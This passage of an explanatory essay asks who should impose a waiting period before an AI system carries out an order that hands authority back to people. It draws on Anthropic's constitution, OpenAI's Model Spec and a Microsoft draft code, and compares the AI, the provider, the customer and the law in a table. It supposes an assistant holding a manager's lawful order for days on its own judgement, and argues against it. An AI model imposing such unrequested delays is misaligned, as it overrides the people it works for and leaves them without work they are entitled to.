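Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, permits Claude to object openly by raising concerns, proposing alternatives, asking for further authorisation or declining to take part. It says a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. It also warns that waiting for people can waste a lot of time, and asks Claude to keep working productively in the meantime where it can. It rules out sabotage and secretly withholding effort. If Claude declines to do something, it should not hand over a weaker result while pretending otherwise.

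OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, takes a similar position. A model should either make its best effort to follow instructions or be clear about where it falls short. Before acting, it should weigh the downsides of asking a question against those of a misunderstanding, especially if the result would be hard to reverse. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task, and under it a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

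Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules, an assistant could tell the manager that removing the sign-off looks like a mistake, or ask whether her superior has agreed. Neither company's rules give a model a general power to hold a lawful order for a week in case the user reconsiders. OpenAI's Model Spec also tells models not to take it upon themselves to enforce laws or morality. A delay of several days would therefore need to come from a rule that people had set, which the assistant could explain and follow.

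### Who should set the rule

| Who imposes the delay | Claim to authority | Consistency | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, by its own judgement | Weak, because nobody has agreed to the rule | Low | Arbitrary delays that are hard to appeal |
| The provider, by published policy | Customers can read the policy before they buy | The same for every customer of that provider | The policy serves the provider's income |
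| The customer organisation | It already decides what its managers may do | The same within the organisation | It drops the rule when costs rise |
| The law | Elected legislators pass it and courts can review it | The same for every provider | A poor rule affects everyone and is slow to change |

An AI system that used its own judgement could fit the delay to the case, as Tymkovich thought New Mexico should have done. It might hold an order that looked hasty and let a well-prepared one through. But it would be guessing at the manager's state of mind from a few messages. It would also have power like that of the New York officials who could refuse a permit to anyone whose reasons did not satisfy them.

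It would also be inconsistent, because the same model can respond differently to the same request. Suppose an assistant would delay an order like the manager's 60% of the time, and each attempt is independent. A manager who asks only once has a 40% chance of getting the order through without delay, but one who tries up to three times has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³), so the people most determined to avoid the delay would usually succeed.

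A published policy removes most of that arbitrariness, but the provider can still profit from the delay. Suppose an office sends an AI system 1,000 claims a week and pays €2 for each one it decides. If the provider makes the office wait five working days before returning the work to caseworkers or moving it to a rival, the provider earns another €2,000, or €1 million across 500 such offices. It could describe the wait as time for reflection.

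A good test of a delay's purpose is whether it slows customers in giving authority to an AI system or in taking it back. The provider loses some revenue if customers must wait before handing claims to the system, so self-interest is an unlikely motive for that delay. If they must wait before taking claims back, the provider earns more and people stay out of the decisions for longer. Orders that return authority to people should therefore take effect immediately, unless the customer has asked for something else. Anthropic's constitution says that the company's interests should get no special weight in how Claude helps people, and the Model Spec bars models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own. But those rules govern how the models behave, and a company could still build a self-serving delay into its billing or account settings.

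A law has the strongest claim to authority and treats every provider alike, but correcting it can be slow. More than a year passed between the Tenth Circuit's ruling and New Mexico's agreement to stop enforcing its waiting period, and for most of that time the ruling helped almost nobody except the two buyers who had sued. A legal rule is easiest to justify for decisions that affect people who have no say in them, such as whether a public office must keep a human sign-off on benefit claims.

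For most other handovers within an organisation, the organisation should set the rule. The city gave the manager her authority and may attach conditions to it, just as it might require two signatures on a large payment. If the city has adopted the delay and told her about it, an assistant that applies it is following her employer's instructions, not overruling her.

That answer does not work for someone who uses an AI system at home, for instance to manage their savings, because no employer oversees them. They could choose a delay, as users of *one sec* did when they installed it. A provider could offer and recommend the delay, but it would need a much better reason to make it compulsory than its own view of how people should run their lives.
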